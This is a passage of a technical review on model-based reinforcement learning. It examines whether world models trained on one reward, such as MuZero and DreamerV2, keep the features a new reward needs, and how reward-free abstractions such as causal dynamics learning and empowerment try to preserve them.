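He and colleagues never changed the reward and measured errors only in predictions of the original one, so the consequences for a new objective are an inference from their results.

A new reward usually calls for actions that the old policy avoided. For example, a robot that has learned to keep door A open almost never presses the switch for door B, but the best policy for door B depends on pressing it. The action sequences that the new task needs are therefore among the least likely under the old policy, and He and colleagues found the largest errors on such sequences.

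The policy network makes this worse. Suppose that it gives B's switch a probability of 1%, that the old favorite action has an average result of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, and that the search scores an untried action at 0. After 50 simulations, the bonus for pressing B's switch is about 1.25 × 0.01 × √50 ≈ 0.09, which is well below 0.5, and the search would not try the switch until about 1,600 simulations. Removing the old policy network would let the search try new behavior sooner, but it would also lead the search through the parts of the model that are least accurate.

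Further training on the new reward would supply the missing data and update all three networks, including the one that builds the latent state, so MuZero could recover door B, though it would be relearning much of its model.

It's also unclear how much of the problem comes from value-based training. Any model learns less about actions that rarely appear in its data, even if it predicts whole images. He and colleagues showed that MuZero's model is unreliable away from its own policy, but they tested no model trained with a different loss, so their results don't show that another training method would have done better. They suggest that losses based on reconstructing observations, or on consistency between predicted and encoded latent states, may generalize better from limited data. Some later versions of MuZero add a self-supervised consistency loss.

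### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Later studies found more problems with value-based training, although most also kept the reward fixed. In *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models*, Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025) prove that MuZero's loss and related losses, as normally used, don't always recover the correct model and value function.

The three-successor example shows how this can happen when outcomes are random. Suppose the action leads to the first or third state with equal probability, with values 0 and 2, and that the loss is the squared difference between the value of a randomly sampled prediction and the value of the observed outcome. A correct model is off by 0 half of the time and by 2 the other half, for an average loss of 2. A model that always predicts the second state, which has value 1, is always off by 1, for an average loss of 1. Minimizing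 this loss therefore selects the wrong model. Its expected value of 1 is correct for the old reward, but if the values change to 0, 1 and 0, it predicts a value of 1 for an action worth 0. Voelcker and colleagues propose corrections to the loss. They also find that deterministic models can be enough to predict values accurately, though calibrated stochastic models still have an advantage.

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, tested whether agents that score well also predict well. One of the agents was TD-MPC2, which learns from rewards and values without reconstructing its observations. It also has a loss that makes each predicted latent state match the encoder's output for the next observation, so it isn't trained only to predict value (Rawat, 2026, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*). Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider recorded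 episodes of random actions, ran each model forward on those actions, and computed how much of the variation in the encoded latent states the predictions explained.

The table gives results for swinging up and balancing a pole. The models in the last two rows received one camera image and the true velocities. LeWM is a world model trained without reward.

| Model and input | Prediction score, 10 steps ahead | Prediction score, 30 steps ahead | Task reward |
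|---|---|---|---|
| TD-MPC2, physical state | 97.4% | 83.4% | 878 |
| TD-MPC2, image and velocities | 79.5% | 5.0% | 865 |
| LeWM, image and velocities | 99.3% | 94.4% | 195 |

TD-MPC2 earned almost the same reward with either input, although its long predictions were nearly useless with images. LeWM predicted far better but did much worse at the task. Task reward was therefore a poor guide to model quality.

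Separate networks trained to read the physical state from the models' latent states recovered positions accurately in most cases and velocities less well, so missing features were not the main cause of the poor predictions. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider, who ran this test, suggest that TD-MPC2's policy and value networks may make up for its inaccurate dynamics model. If so, a new reward would remove that help, because both networks fit the old task. This is also an inference, because their experiments did not change the reward.

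Tamassia, De Smet and Marra (2026) argue in *Towards Zero-Shot Task Transfer with Neurosymbolic World Models* that the latent states of MuZero and TD-MPC2 may depend entirely on the training rewards, so a new task with the same dynamics but a different reward usually requires a new reward predictor. Their own model predicts the reward only from named properties, such as the agent's coordinates, so a designer can substitute any other reward defined on those properties without further learning. But it is based on DreamerV3, which reconstructs its observations, so it doesn't show how a value-only model would transfer.

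*Counterfactual Quotient Models* (2026) trains reward-aware baselines on 32 randomly drawn rewards and tests them on 16 others. Its benchmark scores only the first action, assuming the agent acts at random afterwards. Even a good score would not show that a model trained on one reward can plan a whole task under another. Other researchers have changed MuZero's reward in one part of an environment, which mainly tests how well the model corrects outdated predictions.

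A more direct test would keep a trained MuZero's representation and dynamics networks and train new reward, value and policy predictors on the new task. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (2026) similarly keeps world models trained without a task reward and trains everything specific to the task from scratch.

### Value functions that contain more than they need to

*Inverting the Bellman Equation* (Letcher, Fellows and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that value training can preserve more. The method adjusts a candidate model of the environment until the Bellman equation holds for an agent's learned action values, policies and rewards. If only one model fits, the agent's values already determined the dynamics.

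When there are finitely many states and every action has a single certain outcome, almost any single reward is provably enough to identify the transitions. In the three-successor example, if the action is known to lead to exactly one state, an expected value of 1 means it leads to the second. With random outcomes, for any number of states from four up, there are environments where no single reward is enough, even given the values of every policy at every discount factor. If each action has at most N possible outcomes and the designer knows which ones, N − 1 rewards are enough in general, which matches the count of n − 1 value functions above.

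The theorem for deterministic outcomes covers "almost any" reward in a mathematical sense, and the exceptions are exactly the rewards that let an abstraction discard something. Under the best policy for door A, states that differ only in door B have the same value, so the values can't show whether pressing B's switch opens it.

Letcher and colleagues also trained agents on a simulated two-jointed arm, with four goals that each set a position for the fingertip to reach. The agents' action values were fairly inaccurate, with a normalized error of 0.57, but the model extracted from them had an error of only 0.00012. Policies trained entirely inside the extracted model were close to optimal on three new goals: a fingertip position twice as far from the center as the training goals, a pair of joint angles, and a pair of joint velocities. In a task where a car must climb a hill, agents trained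 on positions and agents trained on velocities produced almost the same model.

These results show that an agent trained on a reward about position can learn value estimates that carry more than position information. But the arm's angles and velocities all affect where the fingertip goes next, so they are causal ancestors of the training rewards. The agents also received the physical state directly and learned several goals at once. Training on one reward from images, in an environment with something like door B, would do much less to make an agent keep the information a new reward needs.

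## Agents that keep the needed features but still fail to adapt

The Local Change Adaptation (LoCA) test changes the reward, unlike most tests of value-based world models. Several of the best-known world-model agents have failed it. The reward changes at a place these agents already had to represent, so a missing feature is probably not why they failed.

### A test modeled on animal learning

The idea behind LoCA goes back to the psychologist Edward Tolman's experiments with rats, described in the survey *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026). Some rats explored a maze that contained no food. When food appeared, they improved abruptly and soon did almost as well as rats that had found food there from the start, because they had already learned the layout.

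Neuroscientists distinguish habitual, or model-free, learning from model-based learning. A habitual learner strengthens the actions that came before a reward, while a model-based learner predicts what each action would lead to and compares the outcomes. If a reward changes in one place, a model-based learner can change its choices everywhere at once, whereas a habitual learner has to experience the consequences along each route. The review *Predictive representations* (2024) describes experiments that use this difference, in which subjects learn a task, relearn one part of it, and then choose again from the beginning.

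van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues (2020), in *The LoCA Regret*, turned this into a test for artificial agents. The environment has two goals, T1 and T2, and only reaching a goal gives a reward. Training has three phases, and nothing tells the agent when a new one begins:

- In phase 1, T1 pays 4 and T2 pays 2. The agent starts from points all over the environment and learns to go to T1 from most of them.
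- In phase 2, T1 pays only 1. The agent starts in a small zone around T1 that it cannot leave, so it observes the new reward but nothing outside the zone.
- In phase 3, the rewards stay as in phase 2, but the agent again starts from anywhere.

The original version measures performance only in phase 3. Wan and colleagues, who used this test in their grid-world experiment on outdated predictions, simplified it by measuring the average return in every phase, from starting points across the whole environment. An agent passes if its return is close to the best possible in phase 1 and again in phase 2, when it can gather experience only around T1.

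### Why a good planner should adapt at once

The grid world that both groups used has a discount factor of 0.97. Since 0.97²³ is just under one half, a reward of 4 is worth more than a reward of 2 unless it is at least 23 steps farther away. The grid is 25 cells by 4, so the best policy in phase 1 goes to T1 from nearly everywhere. Once the reward at T1 is 1, the best policy goes to T2 from nearly everywhere outside the zone.

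An agent with an accurate model needs to correct only its prediction of the reward at T1, because its predictions of where each action leads are still right. If it then repeats the Bellman update over all states, the effect of the lower reward spreads outward from T1 until the agent prefers T2. This takes computation but no new experience outside the zone. The research agenda *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) lists this as an advantage of model-based agents, which should adapt faster when designers change a learned reward model because they can update their value estimates without acting in the environment.

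To measure how far an agent falls short, van Seijen and colleagues tested it at intervals during phase 3, from points about midway between the goals. If f_i is the share of runs in test i that reach T2 in time, and Δ is the number of training steps between tests, the LoCA regret is

Σ (1 − f_i) Δ

An agent that fails every test for 2,000 steps and then passes every test has a regret of 2,000, while one that has already adapted in phase 2 has a regret of 0. The table gives results from the grid world, in thousands of steps. The middle column is for agents that learned the changed task from scratch.

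| Agent | Regret without phases 1 and 2 | LoCA regret |
|---|---|---|
| One-step model, full planning | 7.3 | 0 |
| The same, with five times as many states because of an irrelevant variable | 33.0 | 0 |
| One-step model, updating only the current state's value | 43.0 | 1.7 |
| Two-step model, same updates | 40.3 | 24.9 |
| Five-step model, same updates | 34.5 | 34.8 |
| Sarsa(λ), which has no model | 30.1 | 14.9 |

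The irrelevant variable slowed learning from scratch, but the planner still adapted at once, so the test separates planning ability from learning speed. However, the "poor representation" in this test had too much information. More data could not make up for states that omitted something the new reward needed.

### Results for MuZero, PlaNet and DreamerV2

van Seijen and colleagues tested MuZero on the hill-climbing car task, called Mountain Car. T1 was the hilltop, and T2 was the bottom of the valley at almost zero speed. MuZero's LoCA regret was about 2,240 steps in its best configuration, compared with 7,300 for Sarsa(λ) and 0 for an ideal planner. In other configurations that solved the task, it ranged up to about 6,120. Training the model to predict five steps ahead instead of three lowered the regret for learning from scratch from 15,210 to 12,160 but did not improve adaptation.

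MuZero therefore gained something from its model, but much less than a good planner should on such a simple task. Its record performance on Atari did not carry over to this kind of adaptation. He and colleagues speculate that MuZero may owe its success less to planning than to the way its model helps it represent values and policies.

Wan and colleagues tested PlaNet and DreamerV2, predecessors of DreamerV3 that also learn to reconstruct their observations. PlaNet uses its model to search for good action sequences at each step, while DreamerV2 trains a policy on sequences that its model generates. The agents had to move the tip of a two-jointed arm to one of two targets in opposite corners of a 64-by-64 image. DreamerV2 trained for 1 million steps in phase 1 and 500,000 in phase 2.

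Both agents failed to adapt in phase 2. They train on a replay buffer, a store of past experience that they sample at random. When the researchers kept the old buffer, the agents also did poorly in phase 3, when they could visit every part of the environment again. DreamerV2 kept going to the worse target even after much longer training. The researchers then tried clearing the buffer at each change of phase and refilling it with 50 episodes of random actions. This required telling the agents when the task had changed, and they still failed in phase 2.

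### Old rewards, forgetting and policy-dependent models

The agents that kept their buffers failed because of outdated data. After the change, the buffer holds samples in which T1 pays 4 alongside new ones in which it pays 1. A reward predictor trained by squared error learns the average. If a fraction f of the samples at T1 are old, its prediction is

4f + 1(1 − f) = 1 + 3f

At equal distance, T1 then still looks better than T2 whenever more than a third of those samples are old. *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran and colleagues, 2023) found that DreamerV2 with a large buffer predicted a reward of about 2.5 at T1, the value an even mixture of old and new samples would give.

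A large buffer preserves the old reward, but removing old data lets the network forget rewards that are still correct. In phase 2 all the new data come from the zone around T1, and training a neural network on one region changes its predictions elsewhere. When Wan and colleagues cleared the buffer, DreamerV2 learned the right reward for T1 but forgot the rewards outside the zone, including the one at T2.

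Wan and colleagues avoided this dilemma with a simpler agent that used a linear model. Each input feature responded to only a small part of the state space, so learning about one part barely affected the others. The agent's planner updated the values of states drawn from a large store of past states, and the agent adapted almost perfectly on Mountain Car. When they replaced the linear functions with neural networks, the agent again failed to adapt.

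A model can also fail because it depends on the policy that gathered its data. The two-step model in the table predicts the state two steps ahead from the current state and the first action, so its prediction depends on the second action the policy usually took. Suppose T1 lies to the left and T2 to the right. The phase-1 policy goes left, so the model learns that an agent that steps right will almost always be back in its starting cell after the second step. A planner that uses this model cannot predict that two steps to the right would bring the agent closer to T2. In phase 2 the agent gathers no data outside the zone that could correct this error.

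MuZero predicts one step at a time, but it trains its value network on targets that include values stored in the buffer. Wan and colleagues point out that the stored values for states outside the zone date from phase 1. For a state ten steps from T1, with a discount factor of 0.97, the stored value would be 4 × 0.97¹⁰ ≈ 2.9, but the correct value is now only about 0.7. MuZero's search then relies on these outdated values. *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models* (2021) describes Reanalyse, which reruns the search on stored data to compute new value and policy targets. Reanalyse could update the outdated values, but only if the reward predictor has already learned that the reward at T1 is now 1, and the buffer would still contain the old rewards.

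### Replacing only the outdated data or predictions

Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues solved the dilemma by discarding old data only where new data arrive. Before the main training, their method uses random exploration to learn a distance between states, in which two states are close if one action leads from one to the other. When a new sample arrives in a full neighborhood, the buffer drops the oldest sample there. In phase 2, new samples with a reward of 1 therefore replace old ones with a reward of 4, while samples from the rest of the environment stay.

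With this buffer, PlaNet, DreamerV2 and a simpler neural-network agent all came close to the best possible return in phase 2. DreamerV2 now predicted a reward of about 1 at T1. On a small grid world, the simpler agent needed only about 25,600 samples. The best ordinary buffer held 1.8 million, and with it the agent performed well only briefly before forgetting. Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues tested only reward changes in environments that are easy to explore. They note that if the dynamics also changed, the method would need to keep updating its distances between states.

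In *Partial Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Alver, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and Precup (2024) changed the model instead. Their agent groups states by reward and gives each group its own reward predictor, with the same latent state as input to all of them. In their experiments it always formed three groups: T1, T2 and everywhere else. When the agent detects an unexpected reward, it discards the old samples for that group, freezes the encoder and the rest of the world model, and retrains only that group's reward predictor. It then updates its value function using the whole model.

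This agent adapted faster than agents with the local-forgetting buffer, and it used about as much memory and computation as an ordinary agent. It kept its advantage when the rewards were noisy and when the zone around T1 became slippery in phase 2. Because the encoder stayed frozen, these results are direct evidence that the latent state still held the information the changed task required. However, the method uses the old reward to form its groups, so a state in the "everywhere else" group that gained a reward would share a predictor with every unrewarded state.

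### Newer agents and changed dynamics

Recent experiments with DreamerV3 mostly change the dynamics or the whole task rather than the reward. *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* (2026) adapts robots to changed dynamics and leaves changes to the reward function for future work.

The best amount of old data to keep varied across experiments. In *Characterizing Replay Retention Under Dynamics Shift in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Yang, Thompson and Konidaris (2026) halved the motor strength of a simulated walking robot. DreamerV3 earned an average return of 177 when it trained on its full buffer and 323 when it used only the newest 10,000 steps. The full buffer did better when the motor strength switched back and forth (481 against 290) and when nothing changed (936 against 735). *Forgetting is Everywhere* (2025) reports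 that buffers of intermediate size worked best for Q-learning.

*Changepoint-Aware World Models* (Yang, 2026) compares discarding old data with discarding part of the model. After gravity doubled, a DreamerV3 agent that kept its networks but dropped most of its old data averaged a return of 414, compared with 351 for an agent that restarted its dynamics model and prediction networks and 260 for one that changed nothing. The old representation was still useful, probably because a change in gravity doesn't alter how the robot's sensors describe its body. *Reward-Free Continual Adaptation for Resilient Space Robots* (2026) goes further by freezing the encoder and reward predictor and updating only the dynamics model. For tasks where the dynamics change but the goal doesn't, this is the counterpart of Alver and colleagues' method.

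The policy can also fail when the world model is still accurate. Nijjer (2026), in *The World Model Remembers, the Actor Forgets*, trained DreamerV3 on four small grid-world tasks in sequence, with a replay buffer that kept all past experience. By the end, the agent's return on the second task had fallen to between 0.25 and 0.51 in three runs. The reward predictor still distinguished successful steps from unrewarded ones on that task about as well as when the agent had just learned it.

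Nijjer then froze the world model and retrained only the policy on sequences that the model generated. Ordinary reinforcement learning did not recover the lost skill in any of the three runs. Training the policy to imitate the best quarter of the generated sequences recovered it in all three, without new experience from the environment. The study is small, but it shows that a retrained policy can fail even when the frozen model contains enough information.

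### Finding the component that failed

LoCA changes the reward at T1. An agent needs to represent T1's position to learn phase 1 at all, and it also needs to represent T2, which gives a reward in phase 1. Failing the test is therefore weak evidence that an encoder has discarded a feature. LoCA could test for this if the new reward depended on something irrelevant in phase 1. For example, T1 could at first give a reward of 4 whatever the color of a lamp, and later only when the lamp is green.

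You cannot tell from behavior alone which component failed. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* makes this point about world models in general, and recommends inspecting or altering individual components. The following procedure combines the methods above, using the example of the robot that learned to open door A and now has to open door B.

1. Probe the frozen latent state. Freeze the encoder, collect observations with door B open and shut equally often, and train a small separate network to predict the door's position from the latent state. Test it on new observations. Accuracy near 50% suggests that the feature is missing, though a larger network should confirm this. A second network trained on the raw images checks that the door is visible at all. If the agent plans with a world model, the probe should also read latent states that the model predicts several steps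 ahead, since the encoder may keep a feature that the dynamics model then loses.

2. Refit only the reward predictor. Keep the encoder and dynamics model frozen, relabel varied stored experience with the new reward, and train a new reward predictor from scratch. Using relabeled data from the whole environment removes both the old rewards and the forgetting that LoCA exposes. If the latent state contains nothing about door B, the best prediction is 0.5 everywhere, with an average squared error of 0.25. If the error falls close to zero, the feature is available. The next step is to update the values and policy inside the frozen model. If the agent still fails, the cause is probably the dynamics model, the planner or the policy training, and Nijjer's result is a reason to try more than one way of training the policy.

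3. Retrain the encoder on the original observations with the new reward. If the earlier steps failed and this one succeeds with the same data, the old encoder had discarded the feature or stored it in a form that the other networks could not use. The researcher should retrain the networks that read the latent state at the same time. Nijjer found that a frozen policy lost its skill when the encoder under it kept changing, because the meaning of the latent state had shifted.

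The order matters because retraining everything at once can repair any of these faults, so a recovery wouldn't show which one was present. The first two steps also give more information together than separately:

| Probe finds door B | New reward predictor fits | Likely cause of the failure |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes, and the agent recovers | Outdated reward predictions |
| Yes | Yes, but the agent still fails | Dynamics model, values, planner or policy |
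| Yes | No | Feature too faint or tangled for the reward predictor |
| No | No | Feature missing from the latent state |
| No | Yes | Probe too weak, or the data let the predictor guess the reward another way |

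## Abstractions built without a task reward

Retraining the encoder for a new reward can restore a missing feature, but only after someone has noticed the failure and if the original observations are still available. Several research groups have tried to avoid this problem by deciding what to keep before there is any reward, based on how the environment behaves and what the agent can change in it. In the room with two doors, such a method should keep information about both doors, whichever one is later rewarded, and drop the clock.

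### Sorting variables by cause and effect

Causal Dynamics Learning, the method of Wang and colleagues, starts from a list of state variables and builds a causal graph. An arrow runs from variable i to variable j if the current value of i affects the next value of j. Arrows also run from the action to the variables it affects directly. The graph sorts the variables into three types:

- Controllable variables are those the action affects, directly or through other variables. Both doors are controllable.
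- Action-relevant variables are outside the agent's control but affect controllable ones. An obstacle that can block door A is an example.
- Action-irrelevant variables are all the others, such as the clock.

The abstraction drops only the action-irrelevant variables. The next values of the variables it keeps depend only on their current values and the action, so it preserves an optimal policy for any reward that depends only on those variables. In the room, it keeps both doors and so has four blocks, compared with two in the door-A abstraction.

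To find the arrows, Wang and colleagues test for conditional independence. They predict the next value of j from the action and the whole state, and then predict it again without i. Over recorded steps, they average

log [ p̂(s′_j | a, s) / p̂(s′_j | a, s without s_i) ]

If the average log ratio exceeds a small threshold, i carries information about j that no other variable supplies, and the method draws an arrow from i to j. Suppose each door is open in half of the recorded steps, independently of the other. Removing the clock leaves the prediction of door A perfect, so the average is log 1 = 0. Removing door A's own position cuts the probability of a correct prediction from 1 to 1/2, so the average is log 2 ≈ 0.69.

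They prove that the test identifies real arrows under several assumptions, including that the agent observes the full state and that no variable repeats information another already holds. A state that lists both the joint angles of a robot arm and the position of its hand violates the second assumption, because if one is removed, the other still supplies most of its information. The designer also has to provide the list of variables, and Wang and colleagues leave images to later work.

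The method was tested on a simulated chemistry task with ten objects, each with a position and one of five colors. An action sets the color of one object, and the change spreads to other objects through a hidden graph. For three kinds of graph, the method correctly classified between 99.1% and 100% of the possible arrows as present or absent.

A second environment was harder. A robot arm worked at a table with a movable cube, a fixed cube, a cube that moved at random and three markers that the arm could not touch. The method classified 90.2% of the possible arrows correctly but found only 61% of the real ones. The first figure is high partly because most possible arrows don't exist. The method missed many effects of the fixed cube and the randomly moving cube because the arm seldom ran into those cubes. If it had missed every arrow from the fixed cube, the abstraction would have dropped that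 cube, even though one later task was to stack another cube on it.

Wang and colleagues then froze the dynamics model and trained only a new reward predictor for each of three tabletop tasks: reaching a point, lifting a cube and stacking. A planner used both to choose actions. The robot learned to lift and stack from less experience than agents that used the full state, but the gain on reaching was small. This is direct evidence that one abstraction can serve several rewards. But all three rewards depend on information the method is designed to keep, so the experiment does not test rewards that depend on what it discards.

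The method also helps little when everything interacts. In another environment, five objects pushed one another around a grid. Every variable was controllable, so the method could not drop any.

### Inferring the action from its effects

Other methods work directly on images by training an inverse model, which predicts the agent's action from the observations before and after it. AC-State, which Alex Lamb and colleagues introduced in 2022, trains an encoder f together with a predictor

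P(a_t | f(x_t), f(x_{t+k}), k)

of the first action the agent took on its way from observation x_t to observation x_{t+k}. A limit on the encoder's capacity pushes it to drop features that don't help to identify this action. Bastankhah and colleagues summarize the guarantee. If the policy that gathered the data paid no attention to irrelevant variables, the encoder ignores them too. If, in addition, the transitions are deterministic and the agent can get from any state to any other within a bounded number of steps, the encoder recovers everything relevant to control.

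The condition on the data matters because an irrelevant variable can predict an action without affecting its result. If the robot tended to press A's switch at one o'clock while gathering data, the time helps predict the action, so training pushes the encoder to keep the clock.

Bastankhah and colleagues tested this in a maze with one added channel of random noise. Each action combined a move toward a fixed goal with a push that depended on the noise. When the move toward the goal made up 95% of the mixture, the encoder largely ignored the noise. It encoded the noise more strongly at 60%, and more strongly still at 20%.

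Purely random actions avoid this problem, but they make earlier actions hard to identify because a later press can undo an earlier one. Suppose the robot presses A's switch, presses B's switch or waits with equal probability. After one step, a predictor that observes both doors can always identify the action. After two steps, it can identify the first action only 44% of the time, against 33% for guessing. Rudolph, Chuck and colleagues (2024) argue in *Learning Action-based Representations Using Invariance* that large values of k therefore need data from purposeful behavior, such as expert demonstrations. Small values of k work with random data but capture only what matters for the next few moves.

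Their own method, action-bisimulation, trains an encoder e with a one-step inverse model and then uses it in place of the reward in a bisimulation metric:

d(s, t) = (1 − c) ‖e(s) − e(t)‖₁ + c · E_a [ W(P(· | s, a), P(· | t, a)) ]

E_a averages over uniformly random actions, so the distance does not depend on one particular policy. The constant c, between 0 and 1, sets how much later steps count. A second encoder learns to map states to points that are these distances apart.

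In a grid with obstacles, the one-step encoder responded only to obstacles next to the agent. It has to represent these because, when the agent tries to move and stays where it is, an adjacent obstacle helps identify the direction it tried. With its extra steps, the action-bisimulation encoder also responded to obstacles farther away, though more weakly with distance. In a corridor, it ignored obstacles outside the walls, which the agent could never reach.

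Rudolph and colleagues prove that, with random actions and a one-step encoder that keeps only the minimum information needed, the final encoder has no information about variables that neither affect the controllable ones nor respond to the agent. They do not prove that the encoder keeps every variable relevant to control, and they describe a case where it would not. If a corner of the screen displays the agent's last action, the inverse model can predict the action from that corner and ignore the agent's position. Similarly, if a panel in the room showed which switch the robot last pressed, the encoder could leave out both doors.

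In experiments, action-bisimulation sped up learning on navigation tasks, especially with videos playing in the background. Its final scores were close to those of the one-step encoder (−30.8 against −29.7 on one maze task), while an encoder trained with larger k scored −127.9 on the same random data. The action-bisimulation encoder kept training on each new task because this worked best. The results show that it is a good starting point, but not that its frozen output is enough.

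### Features that reveal which skill the agent used

An agent can also gather its own data in a way that exposes what it controls. Bastankhah and colleagues study methods that maximize empowerment, a measure of how many different futures an agent can reliably bring about. The agent has a set of skills, each of which is a policy with a label z. Its empowerment at state s₀ is

E(s₀) = max over p(z | s₀) of I(Z; S⁺ | s₀)

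S⁺ is a later state, and the mutual information I measures how much that state reveals about which skill the agent used. The robot can reach any of the room's four door settings within two steps, so it can have four skills with distinct outcomes, which amounts to two bits. The clock shows the same hour after every skill, so it reveals nothing about which one was used.

During training, a network guesses the skill from the starting state and the later state:

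q(z | f(s₀), b(s⁺))

Bastankhah and colleagues call f the forward representation and b the backward representation. The forward representation groups states that offer the same possible futures, such as two states at the same spot in a maze with differently colored walls. The backward representation groups states that the agent reaches in the same ways. For example, if a door is locked half of the time, the same behavior leads the agent to the door whether it is locked or unlocked, so the two states share a backward representation. Their forward representations differ because the agent can reach more places when the door is unlocked.

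Bastankhah and colleagues prove that an agent can maximize empowerment with skills that ignore every control-irrelevant variable. Both representations also ignore those variables if the policies and representations carry no more information than they need.

It is harder to guarantee that the representations keep everything relevant to control. In one counterexample, the agent reaches states H and K in identical ways. From either state, action 1 always leads to J and action 2 to L. A third action leads to J with probability 0.2 from H and 0.5 from K. Empowerment favors the two reliable actions, so the skills never use the third, and both representations merge H with K.

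This merger does no harm when the reward depends only on the state reached, because a mixture of J and L is never better than the better of the two. It can do harm when the reward also penalizes actions. Suppose J is worth 1, L is worth 0 and action 1 carries a penalty of 0.6. Action 1 then yields 0.4 from either state, while the third action yields 0.2 from H and 0.5 from K, so the best action differs between H and K.

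Bastankhah and colleagues prove that the backward representation alone separates all states that differ in a control-relevant variable, under three conditions. The control-relevant variables must change deterministically, the objective must measure the outcome after a fixed number of steps n, and for any two settings of these variables, there must be a starting state from which the agent can reach both in n steps. The best mix of skills then reaches every reachable setting, and each skill ends at only one, so end states that differ in these variables correspond to different skills. The room satisfies these conditions with n = 2.

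Because of the last condition, the guarantee doesn't apply if a control-relevant variable can differ between states but the agent has no influence on it, as with an obstacle that moves on its own. For example, if the switches work only before noon, the clock affects what the robot can do. But the hour after n steps depends only on the starting hour, so no single start can lead in n steps to both "door A open at nine" and "door A open at ten."

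The forward representation also omits which action leads to which outcome, and Bastankhah and colleagues present this as a strength. If button X makes a game character jump in one state and crouch in another, with button Y doing the reverse, the forward representation merges the two states because they offer the same outcomes. The agent's existing skills still work because each one takes the full state as input. But a new policy given only the forward representation would not have enough information to choose the right button, even if the reward were simply for jumping.

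METRA, an existing empowerment algorithm, was tested on a maze, a simulated four-legged robot and a kitchen seen through a camera, each with added noise that changed gradually and affected nothing else. The learned representation was at least about 1,000 times more sensitive to control-relevant inputs than to the noise. In the maze, a linear readout of METRA's representation recovered both coordinates almost perfectly, whereas a reward for x alone had made a DBC encoder much less sensitive to y. METRA uses a single representation for each state, so the proof about backward representations doesn't strictly cover it.

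They then froze the representation and trained a new agent on it with the environment's own reward. In all three environments, this agent earned substantially more reward than one given the raw, noisy input. This comes closer to testing reuse than most experiments on bisimulation encoders, because no reward had shaped the representation. However, the comparison did not include an encoder trained on a different reward, and the rewards did not depend on anything the representation had dropped.

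### Goals and outcomes in place of a reward

Bisimulation requires a signal for comparing states, and reaching a goal can replace the task reward as that signal. In *Bisimulation Makes Analogies in Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, Hansen-Estruch, Zhang and colleagues (2022) define a reward of 1 for arriving at a chosen goal g and 0 otherwise. They then compare state-goal pairs, treating two pairs as similar if the agent's policy earns similar rewards on the way to each goal. Shutting a red drawer on the left can therefore be similar to shutting a blue one on the right. A second encoder maps individual states to vectors, trained so that the goal's vector minus the current state's vector matches the vector for the pair.

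They prove that the single-state encoder supports the best policy for any reward that depends only on the state. The proof assumes that every state is a possible goal and that the agent repeatedly tries every action in every state. The goals therefore specify every variable, including the clock. In the room, if the clock moves forward one hour per step, waiting takes the robot from each of the 48 states to a different state. Each resulting state is a goal that waiting reaches from only one state, so the encoder has to keep all 48 states apart. The guarantee covers so many rewards because the encoder compresses almost nothing.

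With fewer goals, the encoder can drop information the goals don't depend on. Hansen-Estruch and colleagues trained on a simulated robot whose goals involved a drawer and, in some scenes, a button. They found that the tasks their encoder for state-goal pairs placed close together matched in the robot's position relative to the drawer or button but differed in the drawer's color and in the other objects present. Ignoring these differences is useful for handling drawers, but a later reward for picking up one of those objects could depend on details this encoder had blurred.

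When the robot saw only an example of the task in a different scene, it succeeded 40% of the time with their method and 28% with the best alternative. On ordinary goals, their method did better on the drawer alone, but an encoder trained to reconstruct images did better on the task with a button (52% against 44%) until the researchers added background video. All of these tests used new scenes with familiar kinds of goals.

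Vereecken and colleagues replace the reward with outcomes, compact observations relevant to reward but not tied to one task. Their abstraction describes a state by predictions of the outcomes that would follow from it. They prove that it allows optimal transfer between tasks in which a fixed plan of actions does as well as a policy that reacts to each new state. For example, in a room without randomness, a robot that knows where it starts can plan every switch press in advance. If the switches sometimes fail, the robot has to look at the doors and respond, so the proof no longer applies.

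Even when transfer applies, it covers only the parts of a new task whose abstract states also occurred in the old one. Vereecken and colleagues widen this coverage by using demonstrations to learn reusable skills on top of the predictions, and report that these skills speed up learning in unseen tasks. Transfer still depends on which outcomes are predicted. If these include the positions of the doors but not the hour, the predictions contain no information about the hour.

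### A reward that depends on the clock

Wang and colleagues' abstraction drops the clock, which is a problem if the robot is rewarded for opening door A only when the clock shows one. How much this matters depends on how the designer writes the reward. Suppose the clock starts at a random hour and moves forward one hour per step, γ is 0.9, and the robot sees both doors but not the clock.

If the robot earns 1 for every step at one o'clock that ends with door A open, it can leave the door open all day and lose nothing. If the reward is for opening the door at one o'clock, the robot has to shut the door before it can earn the reward again. Without the clock, its best policy is to open and shut the door on alternate steps, which earns 0.42 on average, compared with 0.79 for a robot that can read the time. If the robot also loses 1 for an open door at any other hour, the best policy without the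 clock is to keep the door shut and earn nothing, while a robot that can read the time earns 0.83.

The other methods drop the clock too unless something in their training makes it useful:

| Method | When it keeps the clock |
|---|---|
| Causal Dynamics Learning | The clock affects something the robot can change |
| AC-State | The clock affects what the actions do, or the robot's behavior in the data depended on the time |
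| Action-bisimulation | The clock affects what the actions do |
| Empowerment | The clock affects what the actions do, though the proof that nothing is lost no longer applies |
| Goal-conditioned bisimulation | Some training goals specify the hour |
| Outcome-predictive representations | The outcomes include the hour |

Wang and colleagues assume that rewards of this kind are fairly uncommon, which may be too optimistic. A driver has to see a red traffic light, for example, even though it does not change how the car responds to its pedals. Rudolph and colleagues give a more ordinary example, a goal that appears in the scene. The agent can't move the goal, so an encoder that keeps only what the agent controls can miss where the agent is supposed to go.

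An abstraction that merges even one pair of states fails on some reward, however carefully its variables are chosen. Vereecken and colleagues prove that a policy based only on the blocks must choose actions with the same probabilities in any two merged states. For any merged states s and t and any two different actions a and b, suppose the reward is −1 for taking any action except a in s or any action except b in t, and 0 otherwise. An agent that can tell s from t can avoid every penalty. An agent that can't, and takes a with probability p, loses at least 1 − p on average when it starts in s and at least p when it starts in t. Averaged over the two starts, it loses at least one half, whatever the dynamics.

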